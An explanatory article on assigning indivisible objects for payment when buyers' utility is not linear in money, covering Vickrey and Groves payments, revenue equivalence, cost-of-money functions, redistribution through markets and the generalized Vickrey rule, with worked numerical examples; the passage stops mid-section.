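# Assigning objects for payment when utility is not linear in money

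## Assignment with payments and what linear utility makes possible

An assignment problem with payments is the problem of deciding who gets each of several indivisible objects and how much each person pays. Auctions are the familiar way of solving it. Governments have used them since the 1990s to sell radio spectrum, land and vehicle ownership licences. Auction theory, which goes back to work by the economist William Vickrey in 1961, mostly assumes that each person's utility equals the value of what they get minus what they pay. Economists call such utility quasi-linear, because it is linear in money even though it may depend on the objects in any way. The best-known guarantees of auction theory, about honest bidding, efficiency and revenue, depend on this assumption, which does not hold for people who are risk-averse, short of cash or dependent on loans.

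### People, objects and preferences

Morimoto and Serizawa (2015), in *Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences*, use a model that is standard in this literature. There are n people and m objects, plus a "null object" that stands for getting nothing and that any number of people can have. Each person ends up with a pair (a, t), where a is an object (possibly the null one) and t is a payment. Nobody gets more than one real object. This restriction fits some actual sales. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, cite the first British spectrum auction, which limited each bidder to one licence, and public housing, where a buyer usually wants one house. An assignment lists who gets what. A rule, often called a mechanism, turns people's reported preferences into an assignment and a list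 of payments.

Preferences must meet four mild conditions. People prefer paying less for the same object, they prefer any object to none at the same payment, small changes in a payment never make their ranking jump, and for any change of object, some sum of money can make up for it. These conditions are enough to give everyone a definite willingness to pay. A person's willingness to pay for object a, starting from a pair z of an object and a payment, is the payment t at which (a, t) is as good as z. Unless another starting point is named, z means receiving no object and paying nothing.

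In the special case of quasi-linear preferences, a person has a valuation function v, with v = 0 for the null object, and prefers (a, t) to (b, s) exactly when v(a) − t is larger than v(b) − s.

Suppose a town lets two market stalls for one Saturday, and three traders want one stall each. Their values, in pounds, are:

| Trader | Corner stall | Inner stall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 100 | 60 |
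| Ben | 80 | 70 |
| Cara | 50 | 30 |

Ann is indifferent between no stall at no charge, the inner stall at £60, and the corner stall at £100. If she is made £50 better off in each case, she is again indifferent between receiving £50 with no stall, paying £10 for the inner stall, and paying £50 for the corner stall. The gaps between the payments have not changed. *Mechanism design without quasilinearity* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2020) defines preferences as quasi-linear when these gaps are the same in every such list of equally good options. If Ann had a positive income effect, meaning that having more money raised her willingness to pay, the gaps would widen as she became better off.

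Four requirements recur throughout the subject.

- A rule is strategy-proof if reporting one's true preferences is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others report.
- It is efficient if no other assignment and payments would make someone better off without making another person worse off or lowering the seller's revenue.
- It is individually rational if nobody ends up worse off than with no object and no payment.
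- It satisfies no subsidy if nobody receives money for taking part.

The no-subsidy requirement keeps away people who have no use for the objects and would come only for the money. Each of the four requirements also excludes a rule that satisfies the other three. A first-price auction of a single object, where the winner pays their own bid, fails only strategy-proofness if one takes the bids as honest reports. A rule that never sells anything or charges anyone fails only efficiency. Adding a fixed entry fee to a rule that satisfies all four requirements violates individual rationality, and adding a fixed gift instead violates no subsidy.

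### Vickrey payments in a small auction

If everyone reports honestly, the assignment with the largest total value gives Ann the corner stall and Ben the inner one, for a total of 170. Each person's Vickrey payment is the loss their presence causes the others, measured by the others' reported values.

Without Ann, the best use of the stalls would give Cara the corner and Ben the inner stall, worth 50 + 70 = £120. With Ann there, the others get only Ben's £70, so Ann pays 120 − 70 = £50. Without Ben, Ann and Cara would get 100 + 30 = £130 instead of £100, so Ben pays £30. Cara's presence doesn't change what the others get, so she pays nothing. The town collects £80.

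Could Ann do better by lying? Her report can only change which stall she gets, because the charge attached to each outcome depends on what Ben and Cara report:

| Ann gets | Others' value | Ann pays | Ann's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner stall | 70 | 120 − 70 = 50 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Inner stall | 80 | 120 − 80 = 40 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Nothing | 120 | 120 − 120 = 0 | 0 |

If she lowers her bid for the corner from 100 to 80, she still gets it and pays £50. If she lowers it to 60, the town maximizes the reported total by giving her the inner stall, and she loses £30 of utility. In every row, her utility is her own value plus the others' value minus 120. She therefore wants the sum of those values to be as large as possible, and an honest report lets the town choose the outcome that maximizes it.

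### Efficiency without looking at the payments

When utility is quasi-linear, the efficient assignment is the one with the largest sum of values, regardless of what people pay. When everybody's utility is added to the seller's revenue, the payments cancel out, so the total is the sum of values. If that sum is at its maximum, nobody can gain without somebody else, or the seller, losing.

In the other direction, suppose Ann has the inner stall and Ben the corner. A swap would raise Ann's value by 40 and lower Ben's by 10. If Ann gives Ben £25, each of them gains £15 and the town's revenue stays the same. So the original assignment was inefficient, whether the two had paid £5 or £500 each.

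That last clause depends on linearity. If a large payment had left Ann so short of money that she would give only £8 for the better stall, she would not offer the £10 Ben would need to give it up, and leaving them where they were would be efficient. Morimoto and Serizawa make the general point that without quasi-linear preferences the efficient assignments depend on the payments, so a designer cannot settle the assignment first and work out the charges afterwards.

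### Groves payments, and why nothing else will do

The stall auction is an instance of a broader family named after Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, the seller picks the assignment with the largest sum of reported values and charges person i

t_i = h_i(the others' reports) − (the others' reported values at the chosen assignment).

The function h_i can be any function that does not depend on person i's own report. The Vickrey payment sets h_i to the largest total the others could reach without i, which for Ann was 120. The argument for honesty is the same as in Ann's table. After the charge, person i's utility is the total value of the assignment minus an amount they cannot influence, so the assignment that is best for i is also best for the group.

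This works only if utility is linear in money. Person i receives the others' values as a sum of money, which has to count in i's utility pound for pound alongside i's own value. If a pound of payment reduced i's utility more at some levels than at others, i would no longer be maximising the group's total.

Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that only Groves payments both make honesty a dominant strategy (best whatever the others do) and produce an efficient decision. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont had already shown this for the case where people might have any valuation function. Their proof relied on that assumption, so a designer who could rule out some valuations in advance might still have found better payments. Holmström's theorem excludes that possibility whenever the set of possible valuations is "smoothly connected", meaning that one can deform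 any valuation in it into any other along a differentiable path without leaving the set. Every convex set of valuations qualifies.

To sketch the proof, fix the others' reports and suppose that person i's transfer differs from a Groves transfer by an extra amount g, which might depend on i's report. Let i's true valuation vary along a path, indexed by y from 0 to 1, and let m be the point on the path that i reports. Under Groves payments alone, i gets some utility f(m, y), and m = y is the best report. With the extra amount, i gets f(m, y) + g(m), and m = y must again be the best report. Both curves peak at m = y and differ only by g, so g cannot slope there. Holmström first shows that g cannot jump, then that its slope is zero almost everywhere along the path, so g is constant. The argument works because g enters utility as a separate term, worth the same to i whatever i's valuation is and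 whichever object i receives.

The connectedness condition is needed to rule out other payments. Suppose a trader values a single stall at either £10 or £100, and a rival is known to value it at £50. An efficient rule gives the trader the stall only when the trader's value is £100, and any price between £10 and £100 leaves the trader no reason to misreport. The Vickrey price of £50 is therefore one of many that work, and a seller who wants revenue would choose £100. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) works out the efficient rule with the highest revenue for disconnected sets like this one, with charges that can vary more closely with the chosen allocation than Groves charges do. Holmström also gives an example with a continuous range of valuations in which a kink at exactly the chosen decision is enough to allow other payments.

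For sales, individual rationality and no subsidy settle what is left open in h_i. When there are more people than objects, a person i who reports values close enough to zero gets nothing. Individual rationality rules out charging i and no subsidy rules out paying i, so i's payment is zero. This fixes h_i at the Vickrey level, and because h_i does not depend on i's own report, it is at that level for every report i could make. The Vickrey rule is therefore the only one that meets all four requirements on quasi-linear preferences.

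Holmström regarded uniqueness as bad news, because Groves payments need not add up to zero. This is a problem for a group deciding on a shared project, with nobody outside to absorb the surplus, but not for a seller, who keeps the money. Giving up efficiency does not give the designer much more freedom either, at least in the most general setting. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, sets out Kevin Roberts's theorem that, with at least three possible outcomes and no restriction on quasi-linear valuations, every strategy-proof rule that can reach all the outcomes maximises a weighted sum of values plus a fixed bonus for each outcome. With no restriction on valuations, people may care about what others receive, unlike the bidders in the model above.

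### Revenue equivalence

Strategy-proofness requires that honest reporting be best for each participant whatever the others report. Much of auction theory requires only that it be best on average when the others are honest too. Even under this weaker requirement, linear utility tightly restricts payments.

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, considers one object and bidders who are risk-neutral, so that only the average payment matters to them. Values are independent draws from known ranges. Write Q(s) for the chance of winning after reporting value s, and U(t) for the expected utility of an honest bidder whose value is t. If that bidder reports s instead, they win as often as a bidder of value s and pay the same on average, but enjoy the object more by t − s whenever they win. So the lie yields U(s) + (t − s)Q(s), and honesty requires

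U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)Q(s).

The same inequality with s and t exchanged gives an upper bound. For s below t, the two together read

(t − s)Q(s) ≤ U(t) − U(s) ≤ (t − s)Q(t).

Letting s approach t shows that U rises at rate Q(t). The expected utility of a bidder of type t is therefore the utility of the lowest type plus the area under Q up to t. These two quantities also determine the bidder's expected payment, tQ(t) − U(t), because Q(t) is known. So two auctions that give the object to the same people and leave the lowest types equally well off must raise the same expected revenue.

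Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between £0 and £100. If the bidder with the higher value wins, a bidder with value £60 wins 60% of the time. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the rival's bid, which averages £30 when this bidder wins, so the expected payment is £18. In a first-price auction, each bidder bids half their value in equilibrium, so this bidder pays £30 with probability 60%, and the expected payment is again £18.

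The argument needs linearity only in the step where a bidder who imitates another takes on the other's average payment and loses exactly that much utility. If utility were v − c(p) for some curved function c, the same algebra would determine the average of c(p) instead of the average payment, and two auctions with the same average c(p) can raise different revenue.

None of this requires a single object or a simple set of bids. In *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, Milgrom and Segal (2002) showed that the formula linking a person's best attainable utility to its rate of change holds for any set of options, at every point where that rate exists. For many objects, *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) uses a result by Vijay Krishna and Eliot Maenner that if the set of possible valuations is convex, the assignment rule determines each person's strategy-proof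 payment up to an amount that depends only on the others' reports. For the efficient assignment, this is Holmström's conclusion.

### When to doubt linearity, and when to accept it

The usual argument against assuming quasi-linear utility is that payments can be very large. Zhou and Serizawa (2023), in *Multi-object auction design beyond quasi-linearity*, cite the British sale of five third-generation mobile licences in 2000, which raised 2.5% of the country's gross national product. According to Morimoto and Serizawa, the price of a spectrum or vehicle licence often equals or exceeds the winner's annual revenue. They give two reasons why payments this large should violate quasi-linearity. A firm that pays for a licence has less money left for the equipment that makes it useful, so the payment lowers the value of the licence itself. And a firm that borrows to pay usually faces financing costs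 that are not proportional to the loan, so the last million of a bid can be a greater burden than the first.

This argument is based on the size of the payments and is not an estimate of any bidder's preferences, but Bulow, Levin and Milgrom describe the same pressure in *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*. They count budget problems among the main things that make large spectrum auctions complex. SpectrumCo, a new entrant they discuss, had to work around such problems in an American auction and still bought nationwide coverage for about a third less than its established competitors paid. Linear utility is also doubtful for households buying houses, since few families buy anything else that takes so much of their income or needs so large a loan.

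The classical defence of linearity concerns small purchases. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Marshall granted that "every fresh expenditure increases the marginal value of money" to the buyer, but he left this effect out because he thought it mattered in very few practical problems. He made an exception for bread, because a rise in its price drained so much of poor households' income that they cut back on meat and bought more bread. Bread differs from his main example, tea, because it takes up a larger share of the budget.

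Vives (1987), in *Small Income Effects*, formalized this idea. Under certain assumptions on preferences and prices, the effect of income on demand shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of goods n grows and each takes a smaller share of spending. A hundredfold increase in the number of goods therefore cuts the effect to about a tenth. Hayashi (2013), in *Smallness of a commodity and partial equilibrium analysis*, pointed out that a good small enough to have no income effect seems too small for anyone to care about, which makes it unclear what willingness to pay for it means. He addresses this by taking a limit with a continuum of goods, where willingness to pay is expressed as a density and has no income effects.

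Treating Ann's utility as linear should do little harm when a Saturday stall costs £50, since that purchase is close to Marshall's tea. The assumption is riskier for a licence that costs a year's revenue, which is much more like the bread.

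## Describing how utility depends on money, and when rescaling makes it linear

When a licence costs a year's revenue, the seller cannot safely assume that buyers' utility is linear in money, and so has to start by describing how a payment affects a buyer's utility. Some utility functions that look curved leave the Vickrey rule unchanged, and others need only a change of units for the rule to apply.

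### Common forms

Write v_a for a buyer's value for object a, and p for the payment. One way to depart from quasi-linear utility is to apply an increasing function to the net gain:

u = f(v_a − p).

Economists use this form to model risk aversion. If f gets flatter as profit rises, the second £1,000 of profit adds less utility than the first, and the buyer turns down fair bets.

Other models keep the value of the object apart from the burden of paying:

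u = v_a − c(p).

Here c is the cost-of-money function, with c(0) = 0. It is usually convex, so each extra dollar paid reduces utility by at least as much as the one before. Babaioff, Cole and colleagues (2020), in *Non-quasi-linear Agents in Quasi-linear Mechanisms*, interpret c(p) as the utility a buyer forgoes by not having p to spend elsewhere. One of their examples is an advertiser who can buy advertisements on more than one website. If the advertiser moves money from one site to another, it gives up the least useful advertisements first, so moving each further dollar loses more utility. Greenwald, Oyakawa and Syrgkanis (2016), in *Optimal Auctions with Convex Perceived Payments*, apply the same formula to a government with a fixed sum to spend on renewable energy. The bidders are power companies that "pay" in electricity, which may cost more per unit the more they promise.

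Neither formula mentions how much money the buyer has. To bring it in, let w be the buyer's wealth, and suppose that a home makes whatever money is left θ_a times as enjoyable, with θ = 1 for no home:

u = θ_a(w − p).

If θ_a is 1.5, a buyer with £300,000 would pay up to £100,000 for the home, and a buyer with £600,000 would pay up to £200,000. This is a positive income effect. Taking logarithms leaves the buyer's ranking unchanged and gives ln θ_a − ln(w/(w − p)), so the formula can be written with a cost-of-money function that gets flatter as wealth rises. Some income effects can't be written this way. If a firm pays for a licence out of its budget for masts, each pound spent may matter more when it has won a national licence than when it has won a local one. Each object then needs its own curve, u_a(p).

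A buyer with a hard budget B has utility v_a − p for payments p up to B and cannot pay more. Babaioff and colleagues treat this as a cost of money that equals p up to B and is infinite beyond it. Willingness to pay is slightly awkward to define with a budget, because there may be no payment that leaves the buyer indifferent. A trader who values a stall at £100 and has £40 is much better off buying it at £40, but cannot pay £41. The usual convention, which Babaioff and colleagues follow, is to set willingness to pay at £40. A smooth but steep cost of money avoids the problem and, as Greenwald and colleagues point out, behaves much like a budget. With c(p) = p^20, paying 0.9 lowers utility by about 0.12 and paying 1.2 lowers it by about 38, so the buyer acts almost as if they had a budget of 1.

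### A test for linearity

In the stall example, linearity meant that the gaps between equally good payments stayed fixed. For two objects a and b, the buyer's willingness to pay for a, starting from b at a payment of t, is the payment that makes a equally good. The gap is that amount minus t, called the premium for a over b. Linearity requires this premium to be the same for every t.

A designer could test for linearity by asking a few likely bidders what they would pay for the national licence if the regional one cost £10 million, and what they would pay if the regional one cost £200 million. Answers of £60 million and £250 million are consistent with linearity, since the premium is £50 million both times. Answers of £60 million and £220 million are not, because the premium falls from £50 million to £20 million.

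For an object a that the buyer values more than b, the forms above give:

| Utility | Willingness to pay for a, from nothing | Premium for a over b when b costs t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f(v_a − p) | v_a | v_a − v_b |
| v_a − c(p) | c⁻¹(v_a) | c⁻¹(v_a − v_b + c(t)) − t |
| θ_a(w − p) | w(1 − 1/θ_a) | (w − t)(1 − θ_b/θ_a) |
| v_a − p, with budget B | the smaller of v_a and B | v_a − v_b, but at most B − t |

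Only utility that is a function of net gain, meaning value minus payment, can always be rescaled to be linear in money. Suppose instead that a buyer's utility is value minus c(p), where p is the payment and c(p) = p², and that the buyer values a at 20 and b at 8. If b is free, the buyer would pay a premium of up to √12, or about 3.46, for a. If b costs 2, the buyer would pay up to √(12 + 4) = 4 for a, so the premium over b falls to 2. If this utility could be rescaled to be linear in money, the premium would be the same in both cases.

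Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, call preferences that pass the test "parallel", because the curves of utility against payment for different objects are horizontal shifts of one another. The test has to hold only for payments between zero and the most the buyer would pay, since a rule that is individually rational and gives no subsidy never charges a payment outside that range. The utility a parallel buyer loses by paying an extra pound may depend on how well off they are, but at any given level of utility it is the same whichever object they hold.

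Ma and colleagues show that when everyone passes the test, the Vickrey formula stays strategy-proof with willingness to pay from nothing in place of values. They also prove a converse for group decisions with at least three alternatives. Suppose that any pattern of willingness to pay may occur among parallel preferences, and that all but one of the people might each have at least one type of preference that fails the test. Then any deterministic rule that is strategy-proof, individually rational and free of subsidies, and that can reach every alternative, lets a single person choose at fixed prices. In their model the whole group shares one alternative and nothing restricts what people may want, so the result does not rule out good auctions in which each buyer cares only about their own object and takes at most one. The minimum-price rule is available for such auctions.

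With only two alternatives, every preference passes the test, because the only relevant comparison is between the better alternative at some price and the worse one for nothing. A buyer in a single-object auction also faces just two alternatives, winning at a price or losing and paying nothing. A second-price auction in which people bid their willingness to pay is therefore strategy-proof for every form of utility in the table.

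### Why risk aversion can be harmless

A risk-averse buyer can pass a test for linearity because f does not affect a choice between two certain outcomes. The value f(v_a − p) is larger than f(v_b − t) exactly when v_a − p is larger than v_b − t. Ann, the trader in the stall auction, could gain £50 from the corner stall, £20 from the inner one, or nothing. If her utility is the square root of her gain, her utilities are about 7.1, 4.5 and 0, which rank the outcomes in the same order.

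Strategy-proofness concerns one set of rival bids at a time. Once those bids are fixed, each bid Ann could make in a Vickrey auction leads to an outcome with no uncertainty, and she prefers the same outcome whether her utility is v_a − p or f(v_a − p). Efficiency also depends only on how each person ranks the outcomes, because those rankings determine whether two people would both gain from a swap. The Vickrey rule therefore keeps all its guarantees when utility is f(v_a − p). The function f can differ from person to person, and the designer doesn't need to know it.

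This stops being true when a bidder must choose between uncertain outcomes. In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids more gives up some profit for a better chance of winning, and the shape of f affects how much profit they give up. Any rescaling must then also preserve people's ranking of lotteries, which requires certainty equivalents.

### Running the Vickrey rule in units of utility

Buyers with a curved cost of money fail the test, but if they all share the same function c and the designer knows it, the Vickrey rule needs only a small change. Utility v_a − c(p) is not linear in p, but it is linear in c(p). The designer can therefore do the calculation in utility and convert the result into money:

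1. Ask each buyer for their values in utility units. A buyer who finds it easier to state a willingness to pay of W can do so, and the designer computes c(W).
2. Choose the assignment with the largest sum of values.
3. Work out each buyer's Vickrey payment q in utility units.
4. Charge the buyer c⁻¹(q) in money.

A buyer who gets object a and pays c⁻¹(q) has utility v_a − c(c⁻¹(q)) = v_a − q, as in an ordinary Vickrey auction, so reporting true values is still the best strategy.

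Suppose that c(p) = p² and that three buyers each want at most one of two objects:

| Buyer | Value of a | Value of b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The total is largest, at 29, when buyer 1 gets a and buyer 2 gets b. Without buyer 1, the others could reach 14 + 4 = 18. With buyer 1, they get only buyer 2's 9, so buyer 1 owes 18 − 9 = 9 units of utility. Without buyer 2, the others could reach 20 + 4 = 24 instead of 20, so buyer 2 owes 4. The payments in money are the square roots of these amounts, so buyer 1 pays 3 and buyer 2 pays 2.

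If 3 and 2 are the posted prices of a and b, buyer 1 gets 20 − 9 = 11 from a and 8 − 4 = 4 from b, so buyer 1 wants a. Buyer 2 gets 5 from either object, so b is as good as a. Buyer 3 would get 4 − 4 = 0 from b and −5 from a, so getting nothing is as good as b. These are equilibrium prices because buyer 1 can take a, buyer 2 can take b and buyer 3 can take nothing, and none of them would prefer another option.

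They are also the lowest such prices. Object b must cost at least 2, because at any lower price all three buyers would strictly prefer b to nothing, so each would want an object and there are only two. Given that, a must cost at least 3, because at any lower price buyers 1 and 2 would both strictly prefer a to everything else.

If the designer had skipped the conversion in the last step and applied the Vickrey formula directly to the buyers' willingness to pay in money (the square roots of the values), buyer 1 would have paid about 2.74 for a. Buyer 2 would then have preferred buyer 1's deal to their own.

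When each buyer takes at most one object, the outcome is also efficient. Each buyer does at least as well as they would with any other object at its current price. To move a buyer to another object without hurting them, the seller must charge at most that price, and must charge less to make them better off. So any change that helps some buyer and hurts none reduces the seller's revenue.

This argument fails when people want several objects, even if they share a known c. Suppose two identical stalls are for sale and c(p) = p² again. One trader values a single stall at 20 and the pair at 32, and a rival values one at 10 and the pair at 19. The rule gives both stalls to the first trader, since 32 is more than 20 + 10, and charges √19, or about 4.36, which leaves that trader with a utility of 13. If the first trader then sells one stall to the rival for 2, the first trader's utility rises to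 about 14.4 and the rival's from 0 to 6. The rule still gives traders a reason to report honestly, but its allocation is inefficient because the large payment makes the winner value extra money more than the second stall.

Greenwald and colleagues use the same square-root step to adapt Myerson's payment formula to a good that the seller can divide. In their example, c(p) = p² and each of two bidders has a value of 0 or 100 with equal probability. If only one bidder has the high value, that bidder gets the whole good and pays 10. If both have it, each gets half and pays √50, or about 7.07. Expected revenue is 8.54. If honest reporting has to be a bidder's best choice only on average over the rival's possible reports, the seller can instead charge a high-value bidder √75, or about 8.66, in both cases, which raises expected revenue to 8.66. A high-value bidder's average c(p) is 75 under either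 scheme, but the equal payments bring in more money because c is convex.

### When a pound costs people different amounts

The recipe also needs the buyers to have the same c. Suppose two buyers want a single object, and their utilities if they get it are

u₁ = 5 − p and u₂ = 20 − 10p.

If the designer knows both cost functions, the Vickrey rule in utility units is still strategy-proof. It gives the object to buyer 2, who values it at 20 units of utility compared with buyer 1's 5, and charges 5 units, which is £0.50 for buyer 2. Buyer 2 ends up with utility 15 and buyer 1 with 0.

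But buyer 2 would sell the object for anything above £2, and buyer 1 would pay up to £5 for it. If they agree on £3, buyer 1's utility rises to 2. Buyer 2 has paid £0.50 and received £3, and ends up with a utility of 10 × 2.50 = 25. Both buyers are better off and the seller still has £0.50, so the auction's outcome was inefficient.

The rule went wrong by comparing 20 with 5 as if they were in the same units. Buyer 1's preferences could also be written as 50 − 10p, which ranks every outcome the same way. With that formula, the rule would give buyer 1 the object and charge £2. If the designer relied on buyers to report their cost functions, buyer 1 could win by using a larger scale, without saying anything false.

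The remedy here is to divide each person's utility by the utility they lose by paying the first pound, which turns u₂ into 2 − p. Buyer 1 then wins and pays £2, and nobody wants to resell. Babaioff and colleagues scale all their buyers' utilities this way from the start. Rescaling person by person can also work in less obvious cases. In *The Pond Dilemma with Heterogeneous Relative Concerns*, Gola (2024) finds a rescaling that lets utility transfer one for one between co-workers who differ in how much they mind earning less than each other.

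Division works when buyers' cost functions differ only in scale. If paying p costs one buyer p and another p², no choice of units makes their costs equal at every payment. *Simple vs Optimal Mechanisms in Auctions with Convex Payments* (2017) allows for such differences by giving each bidder a separate convex cost function c_i. A designer who knew all of these functions could still get bidders to report honestly in utility units, but would have no reason to expect an efficient result.

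### Efficiency and the largest sum of utilities

When utility is quasi-linear, the efficient outcomes are those that maximize the sum of utilities. The two criteria differ in the two-buyer example, and a designer must meet very different requirements to satisfy each.

Efficiency depends only on how each person ranks combinations of objects and payments, so rescaling someone's utility doesn't affect it, but does change the sum of utilities. Babaioff and colleagues compare a buyer who has value 1 and cost of money p with one who has value 100 and cost of money 100p. The two behave identically in every auction, yet a designer who maximises the sum of utilities has to give the object to the second. They conclude that adding up such utilities makes no sense in their setting, and instead propose "transferable welfare", the sum of what people would be willing to pay for what they get if they started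 with no object and had paid nothing. In the example of buyers 1 and 2, it is £5 if buyer 1 has the object and £2 if buyer 2 has it, whatever the scale of their utilities. It is also the most revenue a seller could collect if the only constraint were that nobody should lose by taking part. It isn't quite a measure of efficiency, because it ignores how the payments people have actually made change what they would pay for something else.

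There is still a case for summing utilities if the scale means something. Suppose buyer 2 is poor, and the 10 in 20 − 10p reflects a judgement that a pound does ten times as much good in buyer 2's hands. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, build a theory of market design on such judgements. In their model, people buy and sell a single type of object, and differ in how much they value the object and how much they value money. The 2018 draft of the paper points out that the standard model ignores wealth in two ways. It assumes that each person's willingness to pay does not change with their wealth, and that a pound is worth the same to society whoever has it. Dworczak and colleagues keep the first assumption and drop the second.

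Suppose a person values the object at k and a pound at m. An option that gives them the object with probability x for a payment of T has utility xk − Tm to them. Dividing by m gives x(k/m) − T, so their choices depend only on k/m, their willingness to pay, and no auction can reveal m separately. In their *Supplement to "Redistribution Through Markets"* (2021), Dworczak and colleagues prove that a more elaborate menu cannot usefully extract anything beyond this ratio. They also show that maximising the sum of utilities is the same as maximising a weighted sum of gains in money, where each person's weight is the average value of money among people with the same willingness to pay. For example, if half of those who would pay £2 have buyer 2's utility, 20 − 10p, and the other half have utility 2 − p, each of them gets a weight of 5.5.

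The 2018 draft gives an example in which the sellers are poor. There are as many sellers as buyers, and their values for the object are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At price p, a buyer with value v gains v − p from a trade, and a seller with value v gains mp − v. If m is 4, the price that clears the market is 0.20. At that price 80% of each side trade, and total utility is 0.64 per buyer-seller pair. If the planner can set only one price, the best is 0.25. All the sellers then want to sell, a lottery picks three-quarters of them, and the total rises to about 0.66. The planner does much better by charging buyers 0.50, paying sellers 0.125 and dividing the difference equally among all the sellers, including those who don't sell. This raises the total to 1, although only half of each side trade.

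The sellers do so well in the last scheme because they receive cash, and the same is true of buyer 2. The resale at £3 took the object away from the poorer buyer, but it raised the two buyers' total utility from 15 to 27. So even a designer who cares ten times as much about buyer 2's money should let buyer 1 have the object, if the money can reach buyer 2. But if a seller gives cash to people who report being poor, many people who aren't poor will say they are. Dworczak and colleagues therefore allow lump sums only to a whole side of the market, such as all the sellers, and study when a controlled price with rationing can target the poorest more precisely.

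The supplement shows that rationing sellers is worthwhile only if those most willing to part with the object value money more than twice as much as the average seller does. Suppose the planner raises the price paid to sellers slightly and rations them by lottery so that the number of sales stays the same. Each purchase costs the planner the full increase, but the sellers together gain only about half of it, because the lottery turns away some who were keen to sell and admits others who were nearly indifferent.

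To apply a threshold like this, a designer has to know how the value of money varies with willingness to pay. *Redistribution Through Markets* takes that knowledge as given, but *Obstacles to Redistribution Through Markets and One Solution* shows that it cannot be learned from demand data alone. Its solution is to observe a measure of the good's quality that varies exogenously. Without such a measure, the designer needs information from another source. In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023), a public body allocates goods of different quality. It observes a public label for each person, but each person's willingness to pay is private and the welfare weights are not directly observed.

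Economists' standard objection to all this is that a government should help poor people through the income tax and leave markets alone. Dworczak and colleagues answer that whoever runs a market often has no control over taxes. In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) study a planner who controls both. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1976 that the income tax is enough if people differ only in their ability to earn, given a condition on how work and consumption interact in their preferences. Doligalski and colleagues extend the result to people with different tastes, but only under three further assumptions: tastes do not affect how much an extra pound of income is worth to a person or how much weight the planner gives that person, and they are statistically independent of earning ability. If any of these assumptions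 fails, intervening in the market can help.

The assumption about the worth of an extra pound is close to assuming linear utility, and it fails for similar reasons. Suppose two people have the same low income, but one needs much more healthcare. If the utility of the money left over is curved, or if everyone must keep a minimum for food, the person with the greater need is shorter of money and gains more from an extra pound. The income tax treats the two alike because it depends only on what they earn. In the version with a subsistence minimum, Doligalski and colleagues find that the best policy subsidises small purchases of the good and taxes large ones, which only people with earnings can afford.

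## How Vickrey payments go wrong

A designer who doesn't know people's cost-of-money functions cannot run the Vickrey rule in units of utility. Under the generalized Vickrey rule, the designer instead asks each person what they would pay for each object if they started with nothing, and treats the answers as values in an ordinary Vickrey auction. This rule is strategy-proof and efficient for any preferences if the objects are identical and nobody gets more than one. If the objects differ, it can give people an object they don't want at the prices they face, and it is then neither strategy-proof nor efficient.

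### Identical objects

Suppose a city sells two identical taxi licences, and four drivers would pay at most £9,000, £7,000, £4,000 and £2,000 for one. The two highest bidders win. If either had stayed away, the £4,000 driver would have won a licence, so each winner pays £4,000. In general, with m identical objects, every winner pays the (m+1)-th highest willingness to pay.

The £9,000 driver cannot affect this price, because it depends only on the other three bids. The driver's own bid determines only whether they get a licence for £4,000 or go without and pay nothing. Willingness to pay is the price at which buying a licence and going without are equally good, so the driver wants to win at any lower price and lose at any higher one. An honest bid, equal to willingness to pay, ensures this. If the driver is risk-averse or has to borrow at a rising rate, that affects only the size of the honest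 bid.

The outcome is also efficient. Each winner finds paying £4,000 for a licence at least as good as paying nothing and having no licence, so would give it up only for a refund of at least £4,000. No loser would pay more than £4,000 for it. The city therefore cannot move a licence from a winner to a loser without making one of them worse off or losing revenue.

Saitoh and Serizawa (2005), in *Vickrey Allocation Rule with Income Effect*, proved that the Vickrey rule is the only rule for identical objects that is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational and never pays anyone. This extends Holmström's uniqueness result to people with income effects, as long as each person gets at most one object. A buyer who wants several units can gain by overbidding, even if the units are identical. Toyotaka Sakai independently reached a similar result in *Second price auctions on general preference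 domains* (2008). He also showed that envy-freeness can replace efficiency as a requirement. Envy-freeness means that nobody prefers another person's object and payment to their own.

Some other fairness requirements cannot be met even here. Kurashita and Sakai (2025), in *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems*, ask for a single benchmark, such as "a licence for £4,000", that everyone finds exactly as good as what they got. The two winners got exactly this, and the £4,000 driver is indifferent between it and getting nothing, but the £2,000 driver finds it worse than nothing. They prove that when there are at least two more people than objects, no rule can meet this requirement along with the usual four. A designer who kept this requirement and gave up efficiency would have to leave the objects unsold unless everyone from the (m+1)-th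 bidder down had the same willingness to pay.

The argument for honesty works whenever each bidder has only two possible outcomes, winning and losing. It therefore also applies to a bidder who needs a particular package of objects, or any one of several packages they consider equally good. *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* (2020) studies such bidders, and gives an example where the generalized Vickrey rule stops being strategy-proof once a single preference of another kind is possible.

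### Choosing between different objects

If the objects differ, a bidder must also get the right one. The other people's reports determine a price for each object, equal to what the others would lose, by their own stated willingness to pay, if the bidder took it. Write W(a) for the bidder's willingness to pay for object a from nothing, and p_a for its price. Maximizing the total willingness to pay means giving the bidder the object with the largest

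W(a) − p_a.

The bidder, however, wants the object with the highest utility u(a, p_a). When utility is linear in money, this is also the object with the largest W(a) − p_a. Otherwise the two objects may differ, because W(a) − p_a is the difference between two payments, and the same difference can be worth more to the bidder for one object than for another.

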